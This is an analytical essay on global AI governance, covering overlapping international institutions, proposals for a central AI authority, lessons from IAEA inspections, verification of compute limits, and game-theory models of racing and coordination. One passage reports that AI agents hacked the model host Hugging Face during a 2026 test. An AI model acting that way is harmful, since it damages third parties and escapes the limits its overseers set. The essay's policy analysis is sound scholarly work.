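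The weak division of labour is the most worrying of these results for anyone who hopes a polycentric system will emerge by itself. American police agencies had mostly divided the work among themselves, but AI institutions apparently had not by 2024. The data end too early to cover the UN panel, the Dialogue or WAICO, though *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) still describes the arrangements as partially overlapping.

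Guey and colleagues looked at fewer institutions but asked what they stand for. They chose fifteen prominent instruments and institutions from four blocs (Western, UN, Global South and Chinese-led) and coded each from public documents. They recorded who may join and placed each case on a breadth scale from 0 for a club to 1 for universal membership. For formal structure they gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored how much emphasis each founding text puts on seven families of principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the seven into an index:

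orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
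| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | States with enough capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO combines universal membership with a focus on sovereignty and development, which no established body does. Only China's own 2023 initiative falls in the same part of their map, and it is a declaration without an organisation. They describe WAICO as a second pole in AI governance.

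How full this corner looks depends on where one draws its edge. The index adds three families and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that gives full weight to all five scores +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1, which could mean that it leans towards development or just that it covers all five families. It is also only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, which scores +1.5, and both are equally open to all states.

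The scores also rest on judgment. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores, though they published their data so others can check. And founding texts don't reflect later changes, such as the network's decision to drop "safety" from its name.

The larger problem is that the draft dates from June 2026, a month before the Shanghai signing. In June, WAICO had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. The agreement that Magliveras describes provides for a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a defined membership, so WAICO would now earn at least four points for formal structure instead of one. The budget point is arguable because the Council still has to adopt financial rules.

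Guey and colleagues made three predictions that can be checked now that the agreement has been signed. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and this has happened. They expected no political condition on entry, and the agreement contains none. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the 2018 Canadian and French proposal. This looks mostly right, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

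### Conflicts, links and gaps

Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring AI bodies for conflicts, coordination and unfilled gaps. So far there are conflicts of principle but hardly any conflicts of law. The Council of Europe convention starts from human rights, and WAICO from sovereignty and development. Georgia has signed both. It faces no incompatible duties today, because WAICO has issued no rules and the convention had not taken effect by the summer. That could change if WAICO began to set standards. For example, if its members agreed on a safety test for public services that ignored discrimination, while the convention obliged Georgia to look for it, a company in Tbilisi might need two sets of tests. The present lack of legal conflict is therefore little evidence that the bodies fit together well, since it mostly reflects how few obligations they have created.

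Some of these bodies coordinate. The UN panel reports to the Dialogue. Since 2025 the OECD has collected companies' reports on how they follow the G7 code, so the G7 does not need to build a secretariat to do this. The safety institutes have run joint tests. WAICO's agreement lists cooperation with other international organisations and convergence with the UN process among its functions, but it is too early to tell whether it will do either. WAICO seems to have no direct working link with the OECD, the G7 or the network. States with ties to both groups could pass information between them, such as Kenya, which signed the WAICO agreement and helped found the network. For now, the two groups meet mainly at the UN.

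Set against the six functions of AI governance, the coverage is lopsided:

- Scientific assessment has two international reports, and Bengio leads or co-leads both.
- Standards exist mostly as general principles. None of the bodies in the first table has specified which tests a frontier model must pass before release.
- Testing has the institutes' network, which depends on national powers and on companies' cooperation. Nobody verifies internationally that a company or state has kept its promises.
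- Enforcement has no international body at all.
- Incident response is close to empty. The OECD catalogues AI incidents from news reports, but no body has the job of warning governments within hours.
- Benefit-sharing has many supporters, including WAICO and the UN, but so far more plans than money.

Another gap is military AI, which none of the eight bodies is responsible for overseeing. WAICO's agreement excludes it, and the General Assembly's resolutions on it don't bind states.

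States have taken on the less demanding functions of publishing, meeting and advising, and left unfilled those that would give outsiders access to secret models or a say over releases. The work they do has also begun to divide along political lines. Guey and colleagues score 15 cases from 0 to 2 for emphasis on closing the AI gap between countries. None of the eight Western-led cases gets a 2, while six of the other seven do. The Western-led group does almost all the testing. This division of labour is emerging because states joined different groups, not because anyone asked which body would do each job best.

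### Polycentric or only fragmented?

Polycentric governance in the strict sense requires independence, mutual adjustment, common rules and monitoring. Taken together, the international AI bodies meet only the requirement of independence, and that imperfectly. None needs another's permission to act, but several, including the UN panel and the Dialogue, decide only what to publish or discuss.

Adjustment happens mainly inside the Western-led group and inside the UN. There are many documents but few substantive common rules. Nearly everyone can endorse "safe" and "trustworthy" AI, but the Geneva statements showed that governments disagree on whether human rights should be the starting point. Mutual monitoring barely exists. Company reports under the G7 code are voluntary, and no state lets a rival examine its most capable models.

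The field is therefore still a fragmented regime complex, though a small part of it, made up of the OECD, the G7 process and the safety institutes, comes closer to being polycentric. Their members adjust to one another and share some principles and test methods, but have little means of checking what companies report. Of the two countries where most frontier development happens, this group includes the United States but not China.

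This standard may be too strict for such young institutions. The UN panel is barely a year old and WAICO has hardly begun, while the metropolitan police systems that the Ostroms admired had decades to settle. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the field. The consultations before the May 2027 Dialogue will be an early test. If the United States and China both accepted "common understandings", these would be the first shared rules to cover the whole field, even if they were not binding.

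## The case for a central AI authority

No international body can inspect a frontier model today, and none can penalise a state or company for releasing a dangerous one. Supporters of a central AI authority think these gaps will stay open until governments create a body with the power to close them. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some harms from AI could be worldwide and irreversible.
2. One country with lax rules could cause them.
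3. Competition punishes a country or company that holds back alone.
4. Only common rules, backed by verification and penalties, remove that pressure.
5. Only a central body can supply those rules, checks and penalties.

Someone could accept the first four and conclude only that states need an agreement. The case for a central institution therefore depends heavily on the fifth.

### From a shared danger to common rules

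The claim that AI could do irreversible harm worldwide rests mostly on expert judgment. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave lower odds, and all of them were judging an event without precedent.

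There is firmer evidence that AI can do accidental damage outside the organisation that runs it. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, but he reports that the UN scientific panel also described current safeguards as "unravelling" after the hack. The incident was serious but not irreversible. Permanent harm is easiest to imagine from models with public weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

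Whether one lax country could cause a catastrophe depends on how many countries can build a dangerous model. If several can, safety is a weakest-link problem, in which the result for everyone depends on the country that does least. For now, the main candidates are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. More countries will probably become capable of building a dangerous model, because the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited by Ho and colleagues. A deal between two governments could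 therefore work for a while and then need more members.

Competitive pressure is harder to measure. On 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both know the most advanced AI is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the two countries are racing at all. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, the pressure comes partly from mistaken beliefs, and better information might reduce it. But a government that prefers mutual restraint still needs to know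 whether the other side is restraining itself.

Nuclear history gives qualified support to the demand for verification. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons for AI from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections each would allow on its territory every year under a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven, Moscow would accept no more than three, and they never reached agreement. Later that year they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect with its own instruments, and left underground tests legal. Without inspectors they could not ban all tests, but they still got a useful treaty by limiting it to what they could check.

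The need for penalties is less certain. Finke expects that great powers under a limit on AI training would comply mainly to protect their reputations, because the material consequences of a violation would be minor. He adds that reputation matters most when states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which may not last.

### The designs on paper

Ho and colleagues proposed four institutions in 2023, of which only the Advanced AI Governance Organization resembles an authority. It would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues listed getting states to take part as one of its main unsolved problems. The Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, the Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and the AI Safety Project would give researchers the computing power and models they need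 for safety work. Three years later, nobody monitors compliance, although the UN panel does much of the work proposed for the Commission.

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. A small council can change the rules quickly, but two governments would set limits for everyone else.

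The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, the coalition would prohibit training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it would have to approve and monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, developers could do as they liked.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the prohibited amount. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

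To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and ban clusters more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips outside monitored sites. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips. The coalition would respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then try other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording seems broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

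Scher and colleagues admitted that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of secret information during inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also wrote that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it, so they suggested starting with transparency measures and adding stricter ones over time.

A related draft treaty, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give more power to a central agency, the ISIA. Under *Article IV*, a state would report any training run in the monitored range before it began, hand over all the training code and let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. The agency could refuse the run if its staff did not get enough access. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the text an illustration and says that its drafters are not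 well versed in international law.

Finke focuses on how such an agreement would end. He looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified the conditions under which it would lapse entirely. For AI, he recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out when states can safely raise the limit on training. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

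Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that relies on an international network of AI safety institutes rather than a single inspectorate. Above a threshold of computing power, the network would audit a developer's models, information security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This would give the existing network of institutes a power it lacks.

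A joint laboratory would centralise the work of building AI rather than inspecting it. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states share equipment too expensive for most of them to buy alone. But CERN has no power over other laboratories, and an AI laboratory like it would be one more competitor. MAGIC, a 2023 proposal that Scholefield and colleagues cite, addresses this by having member states ban advanced AI development everywhere except the joint laboratory. Enforcing that ban would require much the same inspections as the MIRI plan.

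The closest precedent is the Atomic Development Authority, a body the United States proposed in 1946 that would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused to accept the authority's controls while the United States kept its bombs. China could make a similar objection if the United States entered a joint AI laboratory with a lead in the technology and asked everyone to stop AI work outside it.

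Martin and Kelly (2026) present the newest model in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, which covers both the development and deployment of frontier AI. They argue that governments can limit each in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. This answers the objection that AI cannot be checked, but a bilateral agreement could use the same methods as a world agency.

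| Design | What it inspects | Who decides | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Possibly compliance with its standards | Governments, perhaps with companies and other groups | Left open |
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Chips, training runs and research | A council that starts with the US and China | Diplomacy, sanctions, then stronger measures |
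| Draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It) | Code and data for medium-sized training runs | A central agency | Refusal of a run if access is inadequate |
| Limit on training (Finke) | Computing power used in training | Member states; a new organisation sets conditions for raising the limit | Sanctions or the Security Council, but mainly loss of reputation |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Models, security and management | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause in development |

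### What leaders asked for in autumn 2026

Political support for international oversight grew in September. According to Aguirre, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring on the 21st, as world leaders gathered in New York, that humans must keep control of AI. Hallas (2026) reports on what appears to be the same initiative in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, and describes it as a call for a global body similar to one that the AI company Anthropic had proposed. Germany and Canada supported it, but the United States did not. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the 23rd the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

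Guterres made a more specific request two months later, at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. He asked governments to develop within a year a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

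The summit itself put much of its effort into widening access to AI. According to Xinhua, the Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

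In 2023 Guterres favoured a central AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In November 2026 he asked instead for a framework and for oversight, either of which could involve several bodies. The day after Bridgetown, he told the Security Council to build cooperation through the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, which both already exist. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers, he said, had earned trust because governments held them to account.

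The timing is also awkward, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke in Bridgetown. He said he would advise his successor that humanity must control AI to keep "control of our world". An AFP story in the Express Tribune describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. It also reports that American technology executives had agreed to a voluntary code of conduct at a meeting with Trump in September.

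On 16 September, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The candidate, a diplomat, also expected a third world war to be fought partly with AI, according to a Lithuanian report by Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires all its other members to renounce them and accept inspections. A literal equivalent for AI would let the United States and China keep their frontier models while requiring all other countries to accept inspections. She probably meant only that AI needs similarly serious controls, but anyone who wants to use the nuclear system as a template has to decide what to do about this unequal treatment.

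### The atomic agency as a test case

The IAEA is the strongest real example of a central inspector. Each non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, measure samples, put seals on containers and install cameras. Finke observes that states accepted this unprecedented control by an international body because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. He assumes that governments ready to negotiate a limit on AI would have a similar belief in the dangers of AI.

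If inspectors find a breach, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can decide by majority vote to report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency can also cut off its technical help and suspend the country's membership rights, but these are mild penalties for a state that wants a bomb. Serious penalties depend heavily on the Council's permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), each of which can veto a decision.

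The Council's response to the Board's reports has depended mainly on what the permanent members were willing to do. The Board reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions over the country's nuclear programme until October 2006, after its first nuclear test. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

Iraq exposed a weakness in the inspections themselves. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha to check the material it had declared. Iraq was also running a secret uranium enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. In principle the agency could already demand a special inspection of an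 undeclared place, but it seldom had the information to justify one.

In response, the Board approved the standard text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes with 24 hours' notice or less, and take environmental samples that may reveal undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. However, it is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can decline it.

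Iran applied the protocol for two periods, the second from 2016 until February 2021. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its basic inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran responded with a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but by November 2025 they had not visited the bombed enrichment sites. They also could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The agency can inspect only where the host government lets it in, and it may lose access just when outsiders most want information.

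The record also has successes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency probably contributed to this, along with alliances, American pressure and the cost of a weapons programme. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence for the American claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The agency was right, but the United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. An independent inspector can therefore correct a great power's claims but may be unable to restrain it.

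The most useful lesson for AI comes from Iraq. An agency that visited only declared data centres would miss undeclared ones. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues propose using satellite images, power consumption data, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections from the start. Most of these depend on national governments, as they do at the IAEA. In 1993, the IAEA used American satellite photographs when it demanded access to two sites in North Korea.

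### Chips can be counted, but models can be copied

A finished AI model is harder to control than weapons-grade uranium, which is scarce, hard to make and physically detectable. The model is a file, and once someone has stolen or published its weights, no inspector can establish how many copies exist, and anyone with enough suitable chips can run one. The MIRI plan therefore tries to prevent dangerous training rather than rely on controlling finished models. If using an existing model could already cause a catastrophe, states would also have to monitor everyday use, which would be much more intrusive.

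Chips are a better target because frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and few companies can make them. But counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. The same chip can train a new model or answer questions with an old one, whereas a sample of uranium shows how far someone has enriched it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways to check on developers and operators: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a developer has done, and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider the technical methods immature and think that inspectors must first know where the chips are.

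Even with a perfect count of the chips, better algorithms could make a limit that is adequate today useless within one slow round of diplomacy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^24 operations now would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. The largest cluster that the plan would leave unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, running at half its top speed, could perform 10^24 operations in about four years but 10^22 in about two weeks.

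For this reason the MIRI plan also restricts research. *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It would cover better methods for building frontier models, training spread across many locations or ordinary computers, alternatives to machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. This is the hardest part of the plan to accept and perhaps to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inspection is easier because few people can currently advance the frontier and they need computing power to test their ideas. It also predicts that AI will take over much of the research. Interviews with scientists would then reveal less, although the work would still run on chips.

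*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping anyone from acquiring uncontrolled computing capacity, finding capacity that already exists outside the controls, and keeping controlled capacity from escaping. It defines a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computing power at which the policy stops working. Export controls, for example, might stop a country from gathering 100,000 advanced chips but not 100. A central agency would face the same breaking points as any other inspector, so it would have to start early or rely on restrictions that go well beyond counting chips.

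### Does it have to be one body?

Common rules need an agreed text but not a central rule-maker. The 1963 test ban treaty, for example, has no organisation to administer it. Governments could even set common rules through separate national laws. Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers and bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. This might work on a company that needs foreign customers, but it would not stop a secret military project.

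The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent than the IAEA for verification between the United States and China. The two countries checked each other's missiles directly, without supervision by an international agency. They destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The plan by Scher and colleagues also explicitly supports independent checks by the American and Chinese governments, so even an ambitious global agreement would not require the two powers to trust a central inspector completely.

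A central inspectorate becomes more useful as membership grows. Two states need one mutual inspection agreement, while ten would need 45 if each inspected all the others. Most countries also lack the satellites and specialists to inspect a great power on their own. A shared body can spread the cost, use one method everywhere and produce findings that do not come from a rival. Companies might also prefer to show their code to vetted international staff, though governments would still worry about who those staff really worked for.

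A central body has least to offer on penalties, at least if it relies on the UN. The United States and China can each veto Security Council sanctions, so the Council is unlikely to punish either of them. Pressure would have to come from other states. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Finke describes a technical option in which each member holds a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop their development by withholding it. This would be a powerful penalty and would need no central enforcer, but the hardware does not yet exist at scale.

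The claim that only a central body can govern AI globally is therefore too strong. It is most convincing for verification among many states and least convincing for penalties against the two most powerful ones. *International AI Institutions* raises the possibility of one intermediate design, a new body that would coordinate the AI work of many existing organisations, but warns that states have recently tended to extend old institutions instead of founding new ones.

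Any of these designs would depend on competent national authorities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the American process for evaluating frontier AI is voluntary and incomplete, and that China has no agency with clear authority to assess the risks. It predicts that talks between the two countries will take at least a year or two and are unlikely to end in a single arms-control treaty.

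## How separate bodies coordinate without a centre

Separate institutions coordinate easily when each gains by doing what the others do, but they struggle when each gains by breaking a rule that the others keep. AI governance involves both situations. Two governments that want compatible safety tests face the first, and two that each want the other to slow down face the second. Game theory shows why the first needs almost no enforcement, while the second needs inspectors and penalties, whoever supplies them.

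### Agreeing on a standard, stopping a race

Suppose governments A and B must each choose one of two testing standards. Each prefers its own, but neither wants companies to face two sets of tests. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

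If both use A's standard, B gets 2 and would get 0 by switching alone, so it has no reason to switch. The same is true of A under B's standard. Either agreement therefore holds without outside enforcement, and the only difficulty is reaching one. If the two can't communicate, the balanced strategy is for each to pick its own standard 60% of the time. They then match only 48% of the time and get 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 that either would get by accepting the other's standard. They need what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to choose it. A respected body's draft standard can be a focal point even if it isn't binding.

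In a race, each government chooses whether to hold back or push ahead with a dangerous kind of AI.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get one more point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and end up with 1, although both would prefer 3. A joint declaration doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking it.

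Now suppose that inspectors catch a racer with probability d, and that getting caught costs F. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 4 − dF on average. Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − dF, which means

dF ≥ 1

The penalty has to be at least 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and at least 10 if they catch one in ten. The same condition applies when the other side is racing, since 1 − dF is then no better than 0.

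The 1 on the right-hand side is the gain from cheating, and people disagree about how large it is. Martin and Kelly, who think mutual restraint is already the rational choice, would put different numbers in the table. If a government valued winning at 13 instead of 4, dF would have to be at least 10. The formula also assumes that the others can still punish the winner, which is doubtful if the winner gains an AI system that makes it dominant.

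### Dividing the inspection and the punishment

Splitting the work among several bodies changes both the chance of detection, d, and the penalty, F. Suppose three governments each run an inspectorate with an independent 30% chance of spotting a violation. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Suppose also that the total penalty is 2 and each government controls a third of it.

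If the three inspectorates share their findings and trust each other's, a single discovery triggers the whole penalty. The expected penalty, dF, is then about 1.3, and racing isn't worthwhile. If they keep their findings to themselves, each punishes only what its own inspectors saw. The expected penalty falls to 3 × 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.6, the same as with one inspectorate that can impose the full penalty, and racing is worthwhile again. In this example, having several inspectorates helps only if they share their findings and trust each other's.

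The joint chance could also be well below 66%. If all three inspectorates rely on the same country's satellite photographs, it may be no better than 30%. If they split a fixed budget, each could be left with a 10% chance, or 27% between them. Some evidence also makes sense only in combination. One body might notice a large purchase of chips, another an odd electricity bill and a third an engineer's complaint, yet none might suspect a hidden training run. A central inspectorate could run three teams and read all three files, so it has the advantage where the evidence is fragmented and governments don't trust each other enough to pool it.

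Imposing a penalty usually hurts the punisher too, so each trading partner would rather leave sanctions to the others. If five partners each impose a penalty of 0.5 and inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected penalty (dF) is 1.25. If two of them keep trading with the violator, dF drops to 0.75, and probably lower, since the violator can buy more from those two.

A shared finding serves as a focal point for punishment because each partner can expect the others to respond to the same report at the same time. All the partners must accept the report, but whoever produces it needs no power to punish. The IAEA plays roughly this role when its board reports a country to the Security Council.

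### What formal models add

The payoff tables take the institutions as given. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, ask when states would choose to merge two regimes. In their model, states disagree about how much each of two issues matters, and cooperation on one issue can help or harm the other. They argue that only harmful links between issues encourage a merger, whereas the usual assumption was that both kinds do.

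A common method for measuring what AI models can do would help the people who respond to AI incidents, whether or not one organisation did both jobs. But if one body promoted the release of model weights, as WAICO might under its mandate to encourage open-source development, it could cause another body to fail at keeping dangerous weights private. Governments that care about the damage would then have a reason to negotiate over both issues together.

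This theory describes what states prefer, which isn't always what works best. States may keep two bodies apart because the resulting harm falls on someone else. They also have to notice the harm before they can act on it.

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares one global punishing institution with many local ones. The paper is motivated by climate change, but its model is abstract. A population of 100 players forms groups of four. Each player can contribute a tenth of their endowment to a common goal or contribute nothing. If fewer than three members of a group contribute, everyone in that group loses what they have left with some probability, which represents how risky the players think failure is.

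Some of the players who contribute to the goal also pay a small tax to support an institution that fines players who don't contribute. The fine is ten times the tax. A local institution needs one supporter in a group of four, and fines only non-contributors in that group. A global institution needs 25 supporters among the 100 players, and fines all non-contributors. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better, but occasionally change their behaviour at random.

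When the perceived risk was 20%, 56.6% of groups reached the goal under local institutions, compared with 0.05% under a global institution. At 50%, the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%, and most groups would have succeeded without any institution.

The global institution failed at low risk because it undermined its own support. Once nearly everyone contributed, players who paid only towards the goal did slightly better than those who also paid the tax, and others copied them. When support fell below 25 players, fines stopped everywhere at once. Local institutions are much easier to keep going. With only 10 supporters in the population, there is no global institution, but about 35% of randomly formed groups would still contain a supporter and therefore have a local one.

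Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that a polycentric approach is more effective than a single global institution. The main difficulty with applying this result to AI is that disaster in their model strikes each group separately, so a group that reaches its goal is safe even if others fail. With a dangerous AI model whose weights anyone can download, one group's failure could harm every group. If 25 independent groups each succeeded 97.6% of the time, all of them would succeed together only about 54% of the time. At 56.6% each, all of them would succeed together less than once in a million tries.

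The players in the model are also identical and numerous, unlike the few states that host frontier AI, and its global institution depends on voluntary contributions and cannot tax. Vasconcelos and colleagues stress that the mechanism works best in small groups. The United States and China would themselves form a small group, so the model supports an agreement between them as much as it supports a wide network of institutions. It is better evidence against waiting for 190 governments to fund one enforcer than for any particular design for AI governance.

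### A network of networks

The fullest argument for dispersed AI governance is *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Kerry and colleagues want governments to expand the current range of forums and think it would be premature to consolidate them. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for one body to have the necessary expertise. Separate forums can work on different problems at the same time, try different solutions and include different countries. Some will duplicate each other's work, which Kerry and colleagues see as a benefit because it creates natural experiments and some redundancy.

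The main example given is a chain of initiatives that began in the G7, with no central body assigning the tasks. In 2016 Japan proposed that the group study AI. The G7 passed the work to the OECD, which turned it into its 2019 principles. These spread to 44 countries and shaped a G20 declaration. After the release of ChatGPT, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from the leading developers, and the G7 used them as the basis for its 2023 code of conduct. By early 2025, another 49 governments had joined a "friends group" in support of the code, and the OECD had designed the code's reporting system.

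This is good evidence that separate bodies can build on one another's texts. However, each step resembles the choice of a standard, because the governments broadly agreed, wanted similar wording, and found that copying an existing text took less work than writing a new one. None of the steps raises d or F, since nobody checks the companies' reports or pays a penalty for a false one.

The internet's dispersed governance, which Kerry and colleagues offer as a model, has the same limit. An operator that rejects the shared technical rules cuts itself off and gets the 0 in the first payoff table, but a developer that skips a safety test stays connected to its customers and may reach them sooner. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises a broader set of policy questions than connecting computers does, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet afterwards. In both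 areas, some users gain by harming others.

They also expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and see little room for it between the United States and China in bodies such as the UN. Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings, and companies have an interest in avoiding a strong regulator, though Brookings says that donations do not influence its findings. Judged on its merits, the argument is much stronger for shared standards than for restraint.

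### Many standards, few recognised tests

Dispersed coordination has gone furthest in technical standards. The joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had members from 59 countries and had published 21 standards by early 2025, according to Kerry and colleagues. Both the United States and China take part. When UN members negotiated the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they asked the existing organisations to work together instead of adopting the Advisory Body's proposal for a new body to coordinate AI standards.

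But a focal point has to stand out. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that firms don't know which ones to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. A new rule may be better than the existing ones but adds to the confusion, while copying an old rule simplifies matters but entrenches its flaws. The paper, which Google's charitable arm funded, recommends "regulatory interoperability", meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between different countries' rules.

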